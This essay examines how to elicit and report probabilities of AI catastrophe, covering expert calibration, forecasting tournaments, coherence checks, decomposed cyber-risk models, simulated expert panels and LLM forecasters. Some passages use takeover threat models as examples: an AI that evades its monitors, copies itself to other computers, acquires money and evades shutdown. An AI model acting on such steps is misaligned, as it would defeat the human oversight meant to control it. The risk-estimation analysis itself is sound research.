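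Weighting can also change a risk estimate. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants estimated patients' chances of dying within 30 days. Only two of them, both surgical residents, passed the calibration test, and they received 93% of the weight. The weighted estimates ranged from 11.9% to 50.8% across the cases, compared with 20.7% to 62.7% for the plain averages. This doesn't prove the lower figures were right, but someone who published the plain averages would not have known that the best-calibrated participants disagreed with them.

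Critics object that studies often use the same questions to set performance weights and to test them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that some comparisons also measured success with the same formula that sets the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method. Aspinall and colleagues reply that performance weights have also done better when researchers tested them on separate questions, although they could not run that test on their own data. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that other opponents consider lasting differences in skill between experts too hard to measure. Hanea and colleagues themselves think past performance can be a useful guide, but most of the questions in their data resolved within 12 months.

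Another problem, raised by Calleo, is that the scoring treats the questions as independent when several may depend on the same trend, so one surprise can count against a good expert many times. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Questions about AI are especially likely to have this problem because so many depend on how fast AI is improving.

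For extinction, the main difficulty is finding suitable calibration questions. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes these as closely related to the questions of interest, but no question with a known answer is closely related to the end of humanity. The bands are also too coarse, because they test whether one-in-twenty surprises happen about one time in twenty. Twenty questions can't show whether events someone rates at one in a million are that rare.

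Known frequencies of rare events are more useful for choosing a response format. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that a researcher could ask in several ways for the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge, then see which way produced answers closest to the truth. An early experiment with a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking give more accurate answers, though Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold up.

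A method that produces lower answers is not always more accurate. In Fischhoff and MacGregor's disease study, answers to the question most like "1 in X" overstated the death rate from influenza by a factor of 26, while answers to the question about 100,000 people overstated it by a factor of 393. For cancer, however, answers to the first question were too low by a factor of 234, and answers to the second by a factor of only 3.4. If percentage answers overstate known one-in-100,000 risks by a factor of a thousand, a publisher has good reason to distrust a percentage for extinction. But dividing that percentage by a thousand would go too far, because what people know about AI differs from what they know about a familiar risk such as lightning.

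### Forecasts that have come due

Some of the 2022 tournament's questions now have answers too, and these test judgement about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. It gives detailed results for four of the questions about AI: scores on three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects, and reading comprehension) and the date by which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

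| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics benchmark (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam benchmark (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading benchmark (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts' view by a ratio of 3.7 to 1 (8.6/2.3). All four outcomes depend on the pace of AI progress, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent, which gives about 65 to 1, overstates the evidence. Together they may not provide much stronger evidence than a single question.

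Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose score was about level with the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. The experts were further off on some questions. The median expert expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, while superforecasters overestimated it by a factor of 32.

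Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. It would do equally well at forecasting extinction in every year before extinction happened, so a good score for low forecasts is weak evidence about the probability of a rare disaster.

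Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. Medians may be safer than means here. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts make so many extreme errors that an average may never converge, however many people it includes.

None of this shows whose extinction estimate to believe. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. One reason is that worried and unworried people made similar short-run forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. In the institute's later exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI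 risk, the two camps began about 25 percentage points apart. They expected that learning the answer to even the most useful short-run question would narrow that gap by only about one point.

The superforecasters underestimated AI, but whether their 0.38% estimate for AI extinction should therefore rise depends on why it was low. A forecaster who gave powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving this century, and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did, would put the risk at 0.4%. Learning that it will certainly arrive would raise this to 2%. But Karger says that the sceptics in the later exercise already gave a 90% chance to AI outperforming humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, so certainty about its arrival would multiply their risk estimate by only about 1.1.

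The date of arrival could matter more. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of an AI disaster within 1,000 years, not far below the other camp's 40%. A disaster meant either extinction or the loss of at least half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. If the sceptics mainly thought the danger would come later, faster progress should worry them a lot.

The tournament also rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats this skill as an imperfect proxy for accuracy that must be checked against real outcomes and logical coherence. The best predictors of others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk, which could reflect good judgement or only a good sense of what the others believed.

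### Answers that contradict each other

A coherence test needs no known answers, because the rules of probability limit which answers can be true together. Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100, and an AI catastrophe can't be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Humanity can go extinct only once, so if each extinction has one main cause, the probabilities for the separate causes must add up to the total. (Catastrophes can happen more than once, so their total can be less than the sum, but never less than the largest part.)

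Suppose a respondent gives these answers:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | | 1% |
| Extinction from a pandemic | | 1% |
| Extinction from anything else | | 0.5% |
| Extinction from any cause | | 2% |
| Catastrophe from AI | | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | | 4% |

A researcher could apply six checks:

| Rule | Answers | Result |
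|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2050 ≤ by 2100 | 2% and 1% | Fails by a factor of 2 |
| AI extinction ≤ extinction from any cause | 1% and 2% | Passes |
| AI extinction ≤ AI catastrophe | 1% and 5% | Passes |
| Extinction ≤ catastrophe, any cause | 2% and 4% | Passes |
| AI catastrophe ≤ catastrophe from any cause | 5% and 4% | Fails by a factor of 1.25 |
| Extinction causes add up to the total | 3.5% and 2% | Fails by a factor of 1.75 |

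This person fails half the checks. For a whole survey, the researcher should report the share of all checks that fail, the share of respondents who fail at least one, and the typical size of the failures. It helps to set a tolerance beforehand, perhaps a factor of 1.1, so that rounding doesn't count as a contradiction.

These checks have to use each person's own answers. Suppose three people each put the total risk of extinction at 3%, but one attributes all of it to AI, another to pandemics and the third to nuclear war. Each person's answers are coherent, but the median is zero for every cause and 3% for the total. Comparing answers from different groups is just as misleading.

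Conditional questions allow a subtler test. Today's estimate must equal the average of the estimates that a person would hold after learning the answer to some question, weighted by the chance of each answer. Karger reports that the sceptics in the later exercise put AI risk at 0.1%. They gave about a 1% chance that independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and said that such a finding would raise their estimate to 1%. Writing x for their estimate if there is no such finding,

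0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%, so x ≈ 0.09%.

This is reasonable. If they had said the finding would raise their estimate to 20%, the first term alone would be 0.2%, twice their total, so no value of x could make their answers consistent.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned rules like these into ten automatic tests of AI forecasters. They measured each contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its not happening, the guaranteed profit is

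V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

When p and q add up to 1, V is zero. Answers of 50% and 60% give a V of about 0.01, the smallest value that counts as a failure. An alternative measure is the number of standard deviations between the answers and those of a forecaster who runs a model of the world many times and counts how often each event happens.

This threshold on V is too lenient for tiny probabilities. Someone who gives extinction 1% and survival 99.9% implies two extinction risks that differ by a factor of ten, but V is only 0.005. If the answers are 0.1% and 99.9999%, the risks differ by a factor of a thousand and V is below 0.001. A survey about extinction should therefore measure contradictions by the ratio of the two implied risks.

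Among the AI models that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones were usually also more accurate. The correlation between overall inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.85 for one measure and set of questions, and 0.49 for another. Checks on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, with correlations above 0.9, while some other checks barely predicted it. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts became no more accurate. Inconsistency seems to be a symptom of poor forecasting, so a publisher who makes respondents' answers consistent afterwards does not improve the estimate.

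Checking coherence also can't reveal whether a whole set of answers is too high. If every figure in a coherent set of small risks were a thousand times smaller, the parts would still add up and the longer horizons would still have the higher probabilities. Asking about the same risk in another format is more revealing. The public's two estimates for extinction, 5% and 1 in 15 million, would clearly contradict each other if people's beliefs had stayed the same between the two questions, though the examples of rare events may have changed some people's minds.

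### People who rate every risk high

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Karger suggests that they may share a worldview, for instance that civilisation is fragile or that regulators respond badly to new dangers. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed temperament as an explanation, since anxious people may expect the world to be dangerous. Under either explanation, the high estimates would reflect real beliefs, even if little in those beliefs is specific to AI.

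The correlation could also come from how people use the scale, if some habitually write larger percentages than others who are equally worried.

Asking people about ordinary risks with known frequencies as well, such as lightning or bee stings, could help separate the two explanations. A habit of giving high or low numbers should affect all the answers, while a belief that civilisation is fragile should affect only those about catastrophes. Suppose the logarithms of people's answers for AI and nuclear war have a covariance of 0.5, and those for AI and lightning have a covariance of 0.1. If the two influences are independent, the habit accounts for about a fifth of the first covariance and the belief for the rest. This calculation would overstate the habit's share if anxious people also exaggerate the danger of lightning.

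The tournament provides some evidence that the strongest believers in AI risk do not have a general habit of writing large percentages, because they did not give extreme answers on short-range questions. A habit of inflating only very small probabilities could still explain their high estimates of AI risk, since it would hardly show on questions about benchmark scores or the price of hydrogen.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour another explanation for the extreme long-range forecasts. They suggest that people look more freely for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. If so, worried and unworried participants should differ more on the questions that resolve in 2030 than they did on the first 38.

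## Risk models and AI forecasters as second methods

The methods described so far mostly ask people for the probability of the catastrophe itself. A researcher can instead ask for the probability of each step that would lead to it and calculate the overall probability, or ask language models for a forecast. Either approach could expose errors that a new response format would miss. But both still depend on human judgement, because experts estimate the steps and language models learn from what people have written.

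### Building an estimate from its parts

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a six-step method for calculating a risk from its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyber attacks in which attackers use AI.

They first chose nine scenarios from hundreds of possible combinations of attacker type, target and method of attack. The scenarios ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small business by attackers at the third of five skill levels.

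The next step was to split each scenario into factors. The expected yearly damage is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues split the probability of success further, into stages such as getting into the network and moving between machines. They assumed that an attack fails if any stage fails.

The third step was to estimate a baseline for each factor, assuming AI gives attackers no real help. The data came from incident reports, industry statistics and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team gave one expert a model in which they had falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three.

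In the fourth step, Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities), as indicators of what an AI system can do. In the fifth step, experts linked the benchmarks to the factors by answering questions of the form "If this is the hardest task the AI can solve, how likely is the attacker to succeed at this stage?" They answered for five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the finished model can estimate the risk from AI systems that don't exist yet.

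The last step combines the answers by simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's stated ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage.

### The IDEA protocol and its cost

In the fifth step, the experts followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert answers again, and the organisers combine the second set of answers. Unlike in a classic Delphi study, the experts talk to each other directly. Here, superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasoning.

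Experts answer each question with a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce the overconfidence people show when they have to give a range for a fixed level, such as 90%.

The burden on experts is heavy. The ransomware model had ten factors and five difficulty levels, so each expert made 50 estimates, gave reasons for them, and then revised them. Each estimate took four numbers, so over two rounds an expert could give up to 400. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. Fatigue may explain why one of the nine gave a value three times lower than the baseline they were supposed to start from, and why one gave the same answer at all five difficulty levels of a factor.

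For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### How errors multiply

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, each attack has a 10% chance of success, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50 million a year. An expert who estimates all three numbers at twice their true values gets 2,000 × 20% × $1 million, or $400 million, which is eight times too high.

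If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. A typical error of a factor of two is 0.30 on a log₁₀ scale, and three independent errors of that size combine to √3 × 0.30 = 0.52, a factor of 3.3. With ten factors, the typical combined error is a factor of 9 if the errors are independent and 1,024 if they are all in the same direction. The second case is plausible, because someone who finds AI alarming may overestimate every factor.

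Murray and colleagues saw something like this when they ran the ransomware model with both human and simulated experts. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is too low by a factor of about 37 (0.3³ = 0.027). In the study, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

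The estimates depend on the ranges as well as the best guesses. For quantities with no natural maximum, the method uses a distribution with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the lower and upper limits. If m is $0.5 million and the limits are $0.1 million and $10 million, the mean is $2.0 million. Narrowing the limits to $0.3 million and $0.9 million lowers the mean to $0.53 million with the same best guess. In two scenarios AI oddly seemed to reduce the risk, partly because Claude had replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones.

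### Missing pathways and linked factors

A risk model covers only the pathways that its builders thought of. If an event can happen in several independent ways, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, its total probability is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…

A risk model with two independent pathways to harm, at 2% and 1%, gives a total risk of 3.0%. If the builders overlooked a third independent pathway of 5%, the true total is 7.8%. Engineers can add a "leak" term for unknown pathways, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets it to zero for simplicity. The total is therefore only a lower bound, even if every number in the model is right. The nine scenarios also lean towards kinds of attack that have happened before. This is defensible when estimating cyber crime over the next twelve months, but not when estimating the risk of extinction from AI.

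Ignoring links between factors can distort the total just as much. Suppose an AI system could take control only if it evaded its monitors, copied itself to other computers and acquired money, and that each step has a 20% chance on its own. Multiplying the three gives 0.8%. But a system capable of the first would probably be capable of the others. If each later step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the total is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8%, sixteen times higher. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each stage given success at the one before.

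Their model also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Suppose it is equally likely that there will be 100 attacks with a 10% success rate or 1,000 attacks with a 50% success rate. Multiplying the averages gives 550 × 30% = 165 successful attacks. The true expected number is (10 + 500)/2 = 255, because easy attacks attract more attackers.

Splitting a risk into smaller steps makes each one easier to estimate, and nobody has to write down a tiny probability. Five steps with a 10% chance each multiply to 1 in 100,000. But experts may picture different mechanisms when they estimate a narrow step, and the combined result may not describe any realistic attack. Long chains also tend to produce totals that are too low if experts hesitate to write 99%. Ten steps that each have a 99% chance give a total of about 90%, but if the experts write 90% for each, the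 total is about 35%.

Nobody has yet published a model of this kind for human extinction that others accept as a standard. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, even though the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires "state of the art" methods. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but no such list could be complete for general-purpose AI systems, because they work in open-ended settings.

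Smaller catastrophes are a more realistic place to test whether direct and calculated estimates agree. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports direct estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. A researcher could ask experts to estimate the number of would-be attackers, how many attempts each would make in a year and the chance that an attempt succeeds, then multiply these and compare the result with the 0.3%. It would be better to use new experts for this, because the original ones might adjust the factors to reach the total they had already given.

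### Scalable Delphi

Simulated experts would make such comparisons much cheaper if their estimates were good enough. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this in *Scalable Delphi* with panels of five simulated experts, all run on the same language model but given different professional backgrounds in their prompts. The panels followed the Delphi method, with another language model summarising the answers between rounds.

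Because the true values of the risks are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz first had the panels predict known quantities, the success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks. The panels saw the results of all but one agent and estimated the missing result in a single round. For the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. Their average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for predicting the average of the other agents' results.

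Some of that correlation is easy to achieve. On BountyBench, agents do much better at some types of task than others, and predicting each type's average already gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71. The panels do seem to use real knowledge, though. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on the other two benchmarks fell from above 0.9 to below zero.

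These tests provide little evidence about accuracy on rare events, because an average error of five percentage points, which is good when the answer is 40%, makes an estimate useless when the answer is 0.1%.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier study in which two panels of human experts estimated, for five levels of AI ability, the chance that attackers could develop working malware with the help of AI. On average, the two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from human Panel A by only 5.0 points, so it was closer to Panel A than Panel B was, but it must have differed from Panel B by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0). The Claude Opus 4.1 panel differed from Panel A by 12.8 points. These results show that a simulated panel can agree with a human panel at least as closely as another human panel does, but they don't show which human panel was right.

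One disagreement was about the target event. In a replication of the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave ransom payments well below the human estimates. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the panels' written reasoning showed that most members had multiplied the two to get $165,000. But the question was about the size of a payment when a victim does pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Such a misunderstanding would be much harder to find and fix with a human panel that had already disbanded.

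The panels did less well on distant forecasts. They estimated that melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by about 65 millimetres by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' estimate of 120. For 2300, the two models' own estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking language models about AI catastrophe directly. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses four of the most capable models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. It publishes each model's forecast, and the median of the four, for a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity with AI as the proximate cause. The standing panel had a similar question, about a catastrophe on that scale "directly caused by AI".

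| AI catastrophe | AIRO median | Median expert | AIRO divided by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.6 |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 3 |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 2.5 |

These gaps are small compared with the format effects in the public survey. With an equivalence margin of a factor of three, the 2050 forecasts would be right on the boundary.

The 6% median depends heavily on which models are included. The four forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median is the average of the middle two, so those two must add up to 12%, and both must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. If another model that answered 1.5% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 3.75%. AIRO chooses its models by their scores on an index of general capability, so the group will change as new models come out. The median could then change because of a new model rather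 than new evidence about the risk.

### How good the models are at forecasting

There was little reason to take language models' forecasts seriously in 2025, when *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that the best models still fell short of superforecasters. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. The 2025 paper also found that models forecast worse when asked to tell a story about the future than when asked for a direct prediction, even with the same news articles, so the way a forecast is elicited affects language models too.

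Parity on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee good forecasts of extreme ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the early part of a series of numbers and asked for a range of possible later values. When the series grew faster and faster and then suddenly turned, more capable models did worse. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, compared with +0.61 in series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. On records of measles in American states before the vaccine, more capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead (0.64) but worse at 20 weeks (−0.41).

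The errors were mostly at the top of the range, where the more capable models extended the growth too far. Models sometimes did this even when they recognized that the trend might end. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

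Yes-or-no questions can hide this weakness. In a simulated strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found a correlation between capability and accuracy of −0.42 when they scored the whole range of values, and +0.45 when they scored yes-or-no questions. If one forecaster expects 10,000 cases and another expects 10 million, both get the same score for saying that there will be more than 1,000. Most benchmarks for AI forecasters use yes-or-no questions, so parity on those benchmarks is weak evidence about this kind of error.

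Merrill and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that the most capable model gives the best estimate of a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that AIRO's 6% is too high. The models may extrapolate AI progress too far. However, the 6% is the probability of an event rather than the future value of a series, and the growth in AI capabilities may not stop as an epidemic's does.

### Whether the answers are independent

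Language models' training data almost certainly includes published estimates of AI risk. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models the exact question about extinction or disempowerment from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Someone who saw only the models' answers would think there was a consensus on AI risk, even though the people whose writing the models were trained on disagree widely.

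About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasts or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. The models weren't just repeating the researchers' median estimate, which was 5%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That might reflect better reasoning about the risk, or only differences in training data and later adjustments by the developer.

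Using more models adds little if their errors are similar. If n forecasts have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With four models and a correlation of 0.9, this is 1.08, barely more than one. Giving one model several personalities helps even less than using different models. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and by only 0.5 after mediation. The same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 afterwards.

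Copying can also make two methods agree when they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose the experts' published figure is 2%, and everything else in a model's training would lead it to answer 0.02%, a hundred times lower. If the model in effect takes a weighted average of the two on a log scale, with a weight of 0.8 on the published figure, it will answer

2% × 10^(−2 × 0.2) = 0.8%.

The two estimates now differ by a factor of only 2.5, which would pass a test with a margin of three.

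Lorenz and Fritz partly avoided this problem by replicating two human studies that came out after the models' training data ended. Their approach would hardly work for extinction estimates, because people have been publishing those for years. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training, which only a developer could do. The problem should be smaller for a decomposed risk model, because few people have published estimates of inputs such as how many criminal groups would attempt a particular attack.

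Researchers without access to the training data could still measure how strongly a published figure influences a model's estimate. They could tell the model in some runs that experts put the risk at 2%, and in others at 0.02%. If the model's estimate fell by a factor of 40 when the experts' figure fell by a factor of 100, the weight on the published figure would be about 0.8, because the estimate moved 1.6 orders of magnitude out of a possible two. This would be a rough guide, since a number in the prompt may affect the estimate more than one in the training data. But if the estimates followed the experts' figure that closely, a publisher could not count the model as a second method.

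## Choosing between a figure, a range, a bound and no number

When a publisher asks about the same event in two ways, the answers might agree, differ by a factor of five, or differ by a factor of a million, and each result supports a different kind of statement. AI risk research has no standard rule for choosing between a figure, a range, a bound and no number. Climate science has had one since 2005, and physicists argued over a related problem when they tried to show that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth.

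### The climate panel's ladder

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments, and the quality of the evidence varies enormously from one finding to the next. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out six levels of precision and asked authors to use whichever conveys the most information that their evidence supports:

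| What the authors can determine | What they report |
|---|---|
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, including its extremes |
| The probability of an event | The probability and the assumptions behind it |
| A range | The range, with the chance that the value lies inside it if possible |
| An order of magnitude | The order of magnitude and the assumptions behind it |
| Only the direction of a change | The direction, and why the opposite is unlikely |
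| Not even the direction | The factors that govern the outcome, and the state of the evidence |

The two most precise levels require "high" or "very high" confidence, which authors judge from the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement. When the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors say so in those words and give no probability.

A publisher who followed this strictly could not state a probability of human extinction from AI, because the evidence is thin and experts disagree by orders of magnitude. But a survey measures only what its respondents believe. If several methods give the same answer, a publisher can report that belief fairly precisely, even though nobody knows whether the respondents are right.

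In an earlier version of the ladder, the IPCC (2005) advises authors who can't be confident in a range to use a less precise form. It also says an order of magnitude should stay the same under any reasonable set of assumptions. For a survey, those assumptions include the response format. The IPCC adapted parts of this ladder from a 2005 paper by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai on deep uncertainty in climate assessments, but noted that their approach differed in other ways.

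Replacing two conflicting numbers with the word "unlikely" hides the conflict without resolving it. The IPCC also translates probabilities into words, but the lowest term on its scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it fits both 1 in 200 and 1 in 15 million. Without a scale, words are even less precise. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory committee put numbers on such terms. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied between members by four orders of magnitude.

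### When to ask, and what else to ask

Some questions are not worth putting to experts. Granger Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, argues that researchers should elicit judgements only when the best available research will not provide enough knowledge for a timely decision. AI risk meets this condition, since governments are making rules for AI now. It may not meet another of Morgan's conditions, that somebody has expertise in predicting the outcome. He doubts this more as questions move from natural science and well-tested models towards the behaviour of people and societies, and whether AI causes a catastrophe depends heavily on what companies, governments and criminals do.

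Morgan also prefers showing the range of experts' judgements to combining them, because the combined figure may represent nobody's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise with 22 people who disagreed about AI, the two camps' figures were 20% and 0.12%. The geometric mean is about 1.5%, which represents neither camp's view.

A single probability can also conceal how much a person knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank, so you could reasonably give a star a probability of 1/3. But the one star you have seen only shows that the probability is at least 1/6, and since only two sides are definitely blank, it could be as high as 4/6.

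Lohn calls the second number Belief and the third Plausibility. If C is the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, N the strength of the evidence against it, and I the remaining ignorance, then C + N + I = 1 and

Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C / (C + N).

Two experts can therefore give the same probability for very different reasons:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
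|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers would help readers see whether an estimate of 25% comes from a detailed argument or a guess.

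Combining the answers is harder. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that people may be no better at quantifying evidence than at estimating probabilities. A publisher could avoid the combination rules by reporting each expert's answers separately, but experts may still have trouble quantifying evidence, and the response format might influence these answers too.

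### A procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of advice from climate assessment, expert elicitation and equivalence testing, not an established standard.

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the target event, the equivalence margin and the reporting rule. The rule says which result will lead to which kind of statement, and which methods count as credible. A publisher who decides this afterwards can always find a reason to drop the awkward method.
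2. Use at least two methods whose errors are likely to differ. Collect each person's answers before any discussion, because, as Mastrandrea and colleagues warn, groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it.
3. Test whether the methods agree, using a confidence interval for the ratio between them.
4. Check whether the answers are coherent and, where possible, how well the same respondents do on questions with known answers.
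5. Publish the most informative statement that the results support.

With a margin of a factor of three for agreement and an outer limit of a factor of ten for a range, the reporting rule might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Result | Statement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval for the ratio is within a factor of 3 | A figure | "About 3%" |
| It goes beyond a factor of 3 but not 10 | A range | "0.7% to 4%, depending on the method" |
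| It goes beyond 10, but every credible method clears some level that matters, or the direction of bias is known | A bound | "Above 0.1% by every method" |
| The sizes differ, but the methods rank several risks in the same order | A ranking | "A greater risk than nuclear war" |
| None of these | The disagreement itself | "4% by one method and 1 in 50,000 by the other" |

A study may find that one method's estimate is only twice the other's, but be so small that the interval for the ratio runs from 0.33 to 12. In that case, the publisher can't claim agreement or even give a range, and has to collect more answers or make a less precise statement.

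If the checks in step 4 show that many respondents contradict themselves, the publisher should choose a less precise statement. If they show that both methods make people overstate rare risks with known frequencies, two matching estimates of 3% may both be too high, and "probably below 3%" is safer than "about 3%". This reasoning assumes that the same bias affects questions about AI.

A range of this kind shows only how much the answer depends on the method, and the truth may lie outside it. Readers could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. Even physicists have published ranges that were too narrow. Morgan describes how, for more than two decades, the confidence intervals for the recommended values of the speed of light excluded the best value known today.

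The publisher should also report how much the experts differ and how uncertain each one is. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and individual uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the standing panel's early forecasts, so a range of the experts' best guesses would have left out about half of it.

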